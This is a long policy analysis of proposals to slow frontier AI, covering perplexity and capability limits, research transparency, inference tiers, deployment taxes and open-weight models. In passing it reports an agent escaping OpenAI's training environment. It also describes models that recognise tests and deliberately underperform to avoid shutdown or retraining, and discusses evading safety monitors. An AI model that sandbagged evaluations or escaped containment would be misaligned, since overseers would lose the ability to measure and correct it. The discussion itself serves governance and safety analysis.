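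If everything were public, outsiders could investigate surprising details, and engineers at rival companies could point out breaches. The rules could also be simpler, since they wouldn't have to anticipate every evasion. The METR researcher doubts that governments will adopt this policy, because it would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China.

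Transparency alone probably wouldn't slow research much. A company can profit from being first even if others soon follow, and many researchers like to publish. One of Plan A's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. Under the plan, governments would watch the published research, ban methods they considered dangerous and try to make most improvement come from larger training runs. They would favour methods that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice problems, or that help only in very large runs. The open questions in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* include how to encourage such methods and how much a limit on large experiments would slow progress.

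### Four options and what they would leak

The AI Futures Project compares total transparency with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure site with American and Chinese auditors, and the public sees only redacted reports. But researchers still go home and can remember what they learned. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping researchers and auditors on the site and cutting off nearly all communication. Governments would then have to trust the auditors' judgement almost completely. The last option is to ban large-scale research, as in Plan S.

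The estimates below are rough guesses by members of the project, who say they are not security experts. "Leaked" means that a covert project could use the material.

| Option | Algorithmic progress leaked | Model weights leaked | All progress leaked | Safety-relevant information the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
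| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |
| Ban on large-scale research | None expected | No new models | None expected | No new models to judge |

Even total transparency leaks only two thirds of algorithmic progress, because some of that progress consists of large datasets that would stay sealed. The figures for all progress come from a weighted average:

total leaked = (share of progress from algorithms × fraction of algorithms leaked) + (share from training compute × fraction of weights leaked)

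The project assumes that algorithms, including data, and training compute each provide half of the progress. For total transparency this gives

0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.385

which appears in the table as 38%. The other two options give 24% and 7%. One published version of the table labels the 67%, 47% and 14% as the fractions "defended". That must be a mistake, because the totals come out right only if these are the fractions leaked. Reading them as defended would make algorithmic security the leakiest of the three.

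The result depends heavily on the even split. If regulation cut algorithms' contribution to 20%, total transparency would leak 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.10, or about 21% of all progress. That is less than filtered transparency would leak with an even split. So slowing the discovery of new methods could protect about as much as hiding them.

The last row of the table is too optimistic. A ban on large-scale research would leave small experiments legal, and Barnett's results suggest that small experiments would keep producing useful methods, which covert projects could read about in ordinary journals.

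### Covert projects and published methods

The most serious objection to publication is that nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. If a researcher found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, publishing it would make it available to every government and criminal group. Smaller discoveries could also be dangerous if people used them to improve the many capable models whose weights are already public.

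The AI Futures Project replies that secrecy would probably fail against a determined state, since an important method may be short enough to memorise. It would rather prevent the discovery of dangerous methods and rely on a shortage of chips to limit covert projects. It also worries more about governments making bad rules than about covert projects, and thinks publication would lead to better rules.

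This is a reasonable answer for gradual improvements, most of which help a small project only a little. It is much weaker for a breakthrough that needs few chips, because regulators would hear of it at the same time as everyone else. Secrecy wouldn't fully solve that problem, because if American and Chinese inspectors worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the breakthrough and either could use it in secret. But secrecy has a clear advantage for this kind of discovery, since two governments are easier to deter than thousands of groups.

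### Free inquiry and public judgement

A ban raises the opposite objection, that governments would control what scientists may study, teach and say. The United States has done this before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. American export rules also held back private work on cryptography until 1996.

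Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But they gave up a few specific experiments, whereas the MIRI agreement would end the main work of a large industry.

Scher warns that governments could use the checks used to enforce a research ban for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Officials would have to rely on experts inside the companies they regulate, who have a financial interest in the answer. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, rejects much of the plan but supports its openness, arguing that people can't understand what is happening in AI without open, reproducible science.

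This loss would be greater under a slowdown than under a halt. During a slowdown, companies would keep training more powerful models, and outsiders would need to see the methods to judge whether each new model is safe. There would be less to judge under a halt, and the MIRI agreement would leave existing models available for study.

Making research public can also distort it. A company that had to publish every result might avoid studying how its models misbehave, since the findings would embarrass it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk and calls it safety theatre.

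### Who decides which methods are dangerous

Under either approach, governments would still have to decide which methods to forbid. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which lets a model keep acquiring skills while people use it. The method would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests done before a model's release. Chinese regulators want to allow it, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by telephone until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides.

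*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes. It argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid deciding everything by threats, citing the World Trade Organization's dispute-resolution system as an example. In a reply for the AI Futures Project, one of the plan's authors says the team debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. The author maintains that open research with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

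The MIRI agreement does name a body to classify research, but defines the criteria only with general words such as "significantly" and "dramatically." American and Chinese officials could disagree in that body too about how to classify continual learning, and the dispute could again go to their leaders.

Small improvements may be harder to control than dramatic ones. Another critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company publishing a dataset that makes its model slightly better. In this scenario, rivals copy the idea before American officials have finished asking about it, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over one small change. A later test suggests that the technique also makes models more deceptive, but by then everyone is using it. The critic doubts that case-by-case regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, a twofold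 slowdown would still leave it growing by about 70% a year.

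## Freezing AI at a set level of capability

A limit on capability would spare officials from judging every new dataset and training method. Companies could use whatever chips and algorithms they liked, as long as the resulting model stayed below an agreed level. Such a limit also targets the danger most directly, because people fear what a model can do. Compute is only a proxy for capability, and sometimes a poor one. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each, less than a fifth of the compute used in the largest known runs of late 2025. Some of those models advanced the state of the art.

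A capability limit is difficult to enforce because capability, unlike FLOP, can't be measured in advance. By the time inspectors find that a model is over the limit, someone could have stolen the weights or put the model to work on AI research. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing the copies that developers save during a training run and stopping the run when a copy comes close to the limit, but they would still need a test that both governments trusted.

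### Plan A's pause and OpenAI's moving limits

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the Plan A scenario, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Until the pause, capability keeps rising under a ceiling that the two governments raise together.

The level of top human experts is hard to define because AI is much better at some things than others. AI systems already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a ban on models that outperform the best people at anything would cover models that exist today. If the ban applied only to models that outperform them at everything, it would allow a model that was far better than people at programming and hacking but still weak at running a laboratory. Governments would probably need to set a separate limit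 for each ability they considered dangerous.

OpenAI's proposal of November 30, 2026 sets no fixed level of capability and no dates. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not suggest where to set it, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI had stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September after an AI agent got out of its training environment, and they said the company lost ground to its competitors as a result.

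An international body could do the checking. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called in June for an organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when necessary.

### Perplexity

OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

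log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on. Log-perplexity is the same as pretraining loss.

Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −4.61. Dividing by four and removing the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 1.15, which corresponds to a perplexity of 3.16. The model's average uncertainty was therefore about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 0.79 and a perplexity of 2.19.

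Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. On this view, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts data, tracks the source of progress more closely than a test of any single skill. Perplexity falls whether a company uses more chips or better pretraining methods. A METR researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks this makes it a much better basis for limits than compute, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

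The test text must be new to the model, or a good score may only reflect memory. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code. Its staff, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, consider this a very good test because they know the code isn't public.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on that text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at 0.76. Raising a limit from 0.75 to only 0.80 would have been enough to prohibit the model that produced the mathematics.

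In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

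Nobody can tell from a model's perplexity which abilities it has, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. With a perplexity limit, as with a FLOP limit, governments would therefore have to choose a number without knowing what a model at that number could do.

Log-perplexity scores from different companies aren't directly comparable because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, so that the logarithms of their predicted probabilities add up to −250 for each. The log-perplexity is 1.0 for a model that splits the text into 250 tokens and 1.25 for one that splits it into 200. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting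 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test text for all the leading companies.

### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

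One drawback is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
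| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do, not the most.

OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Don't Worry About the Vase observes. During that time, a limit slightly below GPT-4's value would have stopped GPT-4.5 and probably not much else, while reasoning models transformed what AI could do.

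Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a formula that predicts each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. The limit would therefore leave about half of the progress in place, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

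Ivanov treats this as the most a cap could achieve. Companies under a cap would move people and chips into reinforcement learning, so the other half would probably speed up. The estimate also may not apply to the leading closed models. The step from GPT-4o to o3 was a gain of 22 points on Anthropic's scale, about three years of progress at Ivanov's average rate.

Kaplan also objects that developers could make a model's perplexity worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

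A subtler trick would be to make a model give one correct token in every thousand a probability of e^−100. This would raise its log-perplexity by about 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but users would hardly notice. Auditors could catch tricks like this by reading the training code, or by briefly training the model further to see whether its predictions suddenly improved. But some cases would be ambiguous. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and its perplexity would then measure something slightly different.

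The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of automatically graded practice tasks) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

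Larsen, Lifland and Westover accept much of this criticism. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a perplexity limit, because it would slow progress somewhat and the companies could add other limits later. This seems right for a first voluntary agreement, but a limit that doesn't capture half of progress cannot keep capability fixed for five years.

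Besides loss, Kaplan would track a score for the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors would work within the companies and check the figures.

### Task benchmarks and tests of research ability

A limit based on the finished model's score depends on benchmarks, which stop being useful as models approach the maximum score. MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, is a typical example. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and a limit set at 95% would never have restricted any developer. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

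An index can outlast any single test because its maintainers add harder benchmarks as models approach the top scores on the old ones. But they would then be changing how the treaty measures capability while it was in force. Adding a test on which Chinese models did relatively well could push a Chinese company over the ceiling without any change in its models, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept that from an American organisation.

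Inspectors would also need access to companies' unreleased models. Lifland (2026) points out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic's most capable internal model scored 186.3 on its index, while the best public one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That gap is about as large as the one between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet.

If the main fear is that AI will start improving itself, the most relevant test is how well a model does AI research. METR publishes such tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. One likely reason is that testing models on long tasks takes so much expert labour. To show that a model can do a month's work, testers need tasks that take skilled people a month, and people to attempt them. Thirty tasks with three people on each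 would take 90 months of expert labour. Shorter tasks take less labour but reveal less about whether a model could run a research project.

Measuring the actual speed of research avoids artificial tasks, but it can only be done after the models have been in use for some time. It is also imprecise. The two governments would argue over whether a company had passed a limit of 2× if the estimate had a range as wide as METR's for Anthropic, which was 1.1× to 2.9×.

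All these tests depend on the model performing as well as it can. A model that recognises a test, as models increasingly can, could instead behave more cautiously than it does in ordinary use, or deliberately fail. Inspectors might respond to a high score by shutting the model down or retraining it, so it could have a reason to fail if training had given it goals that either response would frustrate.

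A ceiling would also make developers want low scores on the regulated tests. Companies normally work hard to get high scores, so published results are usually a fair guide to what a model can do. Under a ceiling, a company could give the model poor instructions, withhold useful software or leave one kind of practice task out of its training until the inspectors had gone.

Inspectors could look for hidden ability by briefly training a copy of the model on problems similar to those in the test. If its score rose by far more than it could plausibly have learned from a few examples, the model probably already had the ability. Inspectors could also compare test results with records of the model's ordinary work. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, is less vulnerable to deliberate failure because testers read probabilities from a raw model that has not yet learned to carry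 out tasks. Using both perplexity and benchmarks would make cheating harder, since very low perplexity alongside mediocre benchmark results would look suspicious.

### Why a frozen model keeps improving

Even a perfect measurement of a model's capability would be out of date within months, because users can make a model more capable after it has passed every test and the government has forbidden any change to its weights.

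People can get more from a frozen model without changing its weights. They can connect it to better tools, such as a program that runs its code and returns the errors, or a file where it keeps notes between sessions. They can learn how to phrase requests, break a large job into steps and have one copy check another's work. They can also spend more on inference. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. A perplexity limit would therefore not capture these gains.

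If the agreement freezes only pretraining, further training adds much more capability. At Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, the capability score would rise by about 35 points during a five-year pause like Plan A's. On a similar scale, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Progress at a fixed perplexity would eventually slow if each pretrained model can improve only so much, but nobody knows where that limit is.

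A freeze has to cover the whole system that people use: the model's weights, the software around them and the amount of computing used to run the model. Governments could forbid further training on general skills while allowing small corrections, such as a fix for a security flaw. They could limit how much computing one task may use and retest the model whenever its developer releases new tools. They could not stop users from finding better prompts, so the permitted level of capability would have to be some way below the dangerous level. They also could not freeze a model whose weights are already public.

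### Research and chips during a freeze

Researchers would keep finding better methods during a freeze unless the agreement restricted research too. Larsen and colleagues warn that the resulting overhang of unused methods could leak to a covert project, or let a company that broke the agreement quickly return to near the old trend. They would limit both perplexity and progress in pretraining algorithms. They also argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that governments could release it slowly or never.

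Restricting research requires deciding which work improves capability. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for rules on how companies use their computing power. The definition errs toward counting harmless work as capabilities research, because companies would relabel their projects to escape the limit. It excludes work that needs little computing power, which keeps the rule manageable but leaves out the small experiments that have produced many past improvements in algorithms.

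A freeze becomes harder to enforce as the number of chips grows, even if nobody makes a new research discovery. Gan models two countries, one six months behind the other, that both stop at a set level while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the country behind secretly resumed research on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of the freeze, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips. As the freeze continues, the leader has less time to discover a breach and respond, so both sides must pay for closer monitoring.

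In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and carrying out matched and verified safety research delays it to 25.5 months. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

These numbers come from assumed payoffs and illustrative settings, not from estimates of real countries. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, faster than the 2.25× a year AI 2027 projected for the world's chips, so the real deadline could be later. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. A long freeze on capability would need either a limit on new chips or checks that kept improving.

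### Deciding when to raise the level

Most plans for a slowdown expect the limit to rise eventually, but few explain what would have to happen first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None of the treaties surveyed states specific criteria for when it should end. They mainly set out what happens if a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

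Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" to mean a condition for loosening a limit. The analysis assumes a ceiling on training compute, but the choices are much the same for a ceiling on capability.

| Condition | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None, so that loosening needs everyone's consent | No dispute about whether a condition has come true | The limit may outlast the danger |
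| Fixed term, then a vote on renewal | Easy to verify, with good precedents | The date may arrive before AI is safe |
| Approval by a council of experts | The council can consider new evidence | Governments may disagree with the council about the risks |
| Solutions to listed safety problems | A narrower question for the experts to answer | The list may leave out something important |

A fixed term would also give companies a date to prepare for. If they expected the agreement to lapse, they could stockpile chips and methods and lobby governments before the vote. Plan A's restart in 2040 would carry this risk if the parties announced the date in advance.

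A council could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the limit and recommend loosening it when the difference became small. But one government might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and either might be more cautious than the council. Finke thinks governments would see the council's role as a restriction on their sovereignty and be less likely to sign. The council would have less discretion if it were instead asked whether researchers had solved particular problems, such as proving mathematically that a system meets a safety requirement.

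OpenAI's rule that companies must demonstrate safeguards before passing each limit is a condition of this narrower kind. Kaplan's proposed test of whether models can evade monitors could make it concrete. Suppose inspectors staged 1,000 sabotage attempts and the monitors caught them all. The monitors could still be missing 0.3% of attempts, because monitors with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching all 1,000 (0.997^1000). At that rate, they would miss about 30 of 10,000 real attempts. The result would also apply only to the kinds of sabotage the inspectors had thought of, and a more capable model might find others.

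Finke wants a condition to reflect the true risk above all, then to preserve national sovereignty, then to be easy to verify, and last to have precedents. In choosing this order, Finke assumes that governments take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke therefore recommends combining several of the options. The agreement would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, founded at the start, would work out the conditions for safe development.

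Countries would thus sign without knowing what would later release them. Finke would let them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a country outside the agreement were about to catch up. Finke suggests four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

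## Restricting the use of existing models

Most slowdown plans would let people do almost anything with existing models. The MIRI agreement would keep services such as ChatGPT running, and Plan A would give the public access to the newest models throughout the slowdown. The AI Futures Project calls this access perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results.

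Under one severe exception in the MIRI agreement, owners must switch off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres until better monitoring tools were ready. People would then temporarily lose access to existing models, even though nobody had intended to restrict them.

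Companies and governments already limit some uses of existing models. In early 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its latest Mythos model to the public, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a US government "trusted partner" programme that lets selected companies use the most advanced models before everyone else. Limits like these can reduce misuse, but they don't stop a developer from using its own unreleased model to build the next one.

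### Plan A's three tiers

Plan A sorts inference by what people use it for.

| Tier | Uses | Where the model runs | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk | AI research | Research data centres, on chips that inspectors confirm run only inference | The model's prompts and written reasoning go into the site's database |
| High risk | Building robots, AI chips or chip-making machines; research relevant to engineered pandemics | Inference data centres | The operator logs everything the model does |
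| Lower risk | Everything else, including chatbots and most work in law, medicine and architecture | Inference data centres | The operator may keep none, if the model is behind the frontier |

The inference data centres would run only models on an approved list. Customers could send in any request, but only output that a model had verifiably produced could leave, which would make the weights harder to steal. Guards would carry the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk ones, to the research sites for safety researchers to study.

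Most people would notice little change under this system. Its weak point is the boundary between the tiers, because the purpose of a request isn't always clear. Someone could break an AI research project into small programming tasks and give them to an older model whose use isn't recorded. Filters would still block obviously dangerous requests, and the person would need chips to test the results. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, so some research would evade the restrictions.

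### Using AI to do AI research

Most uses of a model, such as reading X-rays in a hospital, do not improve AI. But developers also use models to write training code and run experiments, which can produce a better model that then does the next round of research. Limiting the use of models for AI research would therefore slow progress more than limiting any other use, and ordinary customers would lose little.

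IFP, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence on automated research in August 2026. Anthropic's models significantly outperformed people given the same amount of time on a task that involved speeding up model training. In an open-ended project on a safety problem, the models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in overall progress at the time. Two months later, METR's investigation at Anthropic did find a speed-up and tentatively attributed most of it to AI assistance.

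This is a problem for the MIRI agreement, which was designed mainly to catch new training. Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to verify that an existing model is not doing dangerous work than to verify that nobody is creating a new one. In August 2025 they could treat this as less urgent, because it was not obvious that the models of the time could contribute much to building superintelligence. An agreement signed now could not make the same assumption about current models.

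IFP proposes moving resources away from automated research instead of banning it. Governments would specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to shift chips and staff towards serving customers, safety research or defences against misuse. Kokotajlo's rule that companies must use 80% of their computing for customers is similar, but would apply before anyone had shown a danger.

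Both ideas are attractive because they would keep the chips in use and give the public more AI. IFP thinks capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. But it leaves open which activities to cover and where to set the thresholds, and those decisions would determine whether its proposal slowed AI development.

### Taxes on deployment

The amount an AI system is used matters more for job losses than for loss of control, and felipecalerof bases the case for deployment taxes on this difference. The more companies buy an AI system that does accounts, the more accountants it may put out of work, so a tax that halved sales would prevent much of the harm. Loss of control depends mainly on how capable a model is, and one copy on its developer's own computers might be enough to cause it. The agent that got out of OpenAI's training environment in September was not serving customers.

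The simplest version is a flat tax on each token a model produces. At a rate of $1 per million tokens, a basic model that costs $0.50 per million would triple in price to $1.50, while an advanced one that costs $25 would become only 4% more expensive. The tax would fall hardest on cheap, weak models, which are probably the most likely to help workers without replacing them.

felipecalerof therefore prefers a tax that rises with capability. Weak models would pay little or nothing, and the rate would climb for stronger ones. This assumes that more capable AI tends to replace workers, which may turn out to be wrong. Automation can create new tasks as well as remove old ones, and even AI that assists people can cost jobs if a few very productive workers displace their colleagues. felipecalerof would let the evidence decide:

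- If job losses follow the most capable models, the tax should rise with capability.
- If they follow the total amount of AI use, a flat tax is better.
- If AI isn't replacing workers even at high capability, there is no need for a tax.

Either tax would raise money just as governments might be collecting less from wages.

A tax that rises with capability requires an official ranking of models, which felipecalerof admits is hard to produce. Computing used per answer is a poor measure of capability, since an efficient new model may use less than a weaker old one. Benchmarks go out of date, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can fairly compare models from different years.

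A tax based on price would be a poor substitute for one based on capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an open-weight model that scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one index and cost 30% as much. The tax would treat these two models very differently even though their scores were nearly equal. Overall scores are also an imperfect basis for a tax, because a specialised model could score badly and still replace most translators.

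A deployment tax might also slow development. AI companies pay for research with revenue and the investment it attracts, so lower sales would leave them with less to spend. felipecalerof accepts this but considers the effect too indirect to control progress. The tax could even speed up development in the short run, because a company whose customers bought less would have spare chips that its own researchers would want to use. A government that wanted a deployment tax to slow development would also need to cap research compute.

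A tax also works badly when the most dangerous buyers are willing to pay the most. A company that expects an AI researcher to produce a breakthrough will pay a rate that would drive away a school or a small business. This is another reason to restrict AI research directly instead of taxing it.

### Moratoriums on data centres

A moratorium on new data centres could be enforced without ranking models or judging what customers do with them. Inspectors would only have to look for large construction sites, which are hard to hide. But the restriction is crude. If the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise grow 2.25× a year, as AI 2027 projected, two years without growth would leave everyone with about a fifth of the computing power they would have had.

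Customers would probably bear most of that loss. A moratorium doesn't determine how companies use the chips they already have, and a company racing its competitors might serve fewer people to keep its research going. It could also replace old chips with faster ones in the same buildings unless the rules prevented that. The policy could reduce hospitals' and small businesses' access to AI while the riskiest use continued.

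felipecalerof adds that slower spread of weaker AI would cost society a chance to find out how well its institutions cope. IFP fears that governments might adopt such a ban in haste if the public became alarmed, and points out that it would also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems. A moratorium makes more sense as a temporary measure while governments build a system for monitoring chips, since every new site would add to the work.

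### Models that anyone can download

Taxes and access rules have to be enforced against someone, usually the company that runs the model. But users can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, and nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict further training of published models but not their use.

The best open-weight models are close to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between it and the first publicly available closed model with a benchmark score at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

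Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Other major releases were between 71 and 175 days behind. Mozilla instead used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and got a lag of about 4.4 months. If closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). All these figures compare published models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

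Running Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, takes expensive equipment but not a data centre. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which fill 1,100 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits each. The largest cluster that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so Ergo would fit on it.

Such a cluster could not replace a large AI service, though. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its weights for each token, which takes roughly 110 billion operations. With the chips at a tenth of full speed, the cluster would produce

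16 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (1.1 × 10^11) ≈ 14,500 tokens per second

or about 1.3 billion a day. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Matching that would take around 32,000 of these clusters.

A deployment limit could cover most use of open-weight models, because governments can tax or license companies that host them, such as Fireworks, just as they can OpenAI. This would help with job losses, which depend on large-scale use. It would do little to stop a small group from using a downloaded model to design a weapon, since the group might need very little output from the model.

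Open-weight models also limit how high a tax can go. Suppose a task is worth $12 to a company when the best closed model does it and $9 when a downloaded model does. If the closed model costs $4 and the downloaded one $3, the company gains $8 from the closed model and $6 from the downloaded one. A tax of more than $2 on the closed model would lead the company to run the downloaded model on its own chips instead. According to Cloutier and colleagues, open-weight models can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue, so the highest workable tax on that work may be quite low.

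### A limit today or before the next release

If a limit on use had started on December 3, anyone with suitable chips could still have run a model at Kimi's level. The limit could have blocked access only to abilities that closed models had gained since early September, because abilities that appeared in public models before then were probably already available to download.

Even this small advantage would disappear if companies could keep publishing weights. If open-weight models kept trailing closed ones by as little as they have recently, one would match Claude Fable 5.2 within a few months of Fable 5.2's release. After that, restrictions on Fable 5.2 would inconvenience law-abiding customers and stop hardly anyone else. The same would happen with each later model, so restrictions would only ever limit access to the last few months of progress.

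If governments agreed before the next major release to stop the publication of downloadable models, those already available would stay near a score of 337, while companies and inspectors kept control of anything stronger. The gap between downloadable models and the strongest ones could grow from three months to years. This would be one of the least burdensome restrictions to adopt because people would keep every model they already had, but it loses value with each release that comes before the agreement.

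Every country with a capable developer would have to take part, because a single developer publishing its model's weights would be enough to undermine the restriction. Companies would also have to protect their weights from theft, which would have the same effect as publication. Users would still improve the models they already had through better tools and prompts or further training on hidden chips.

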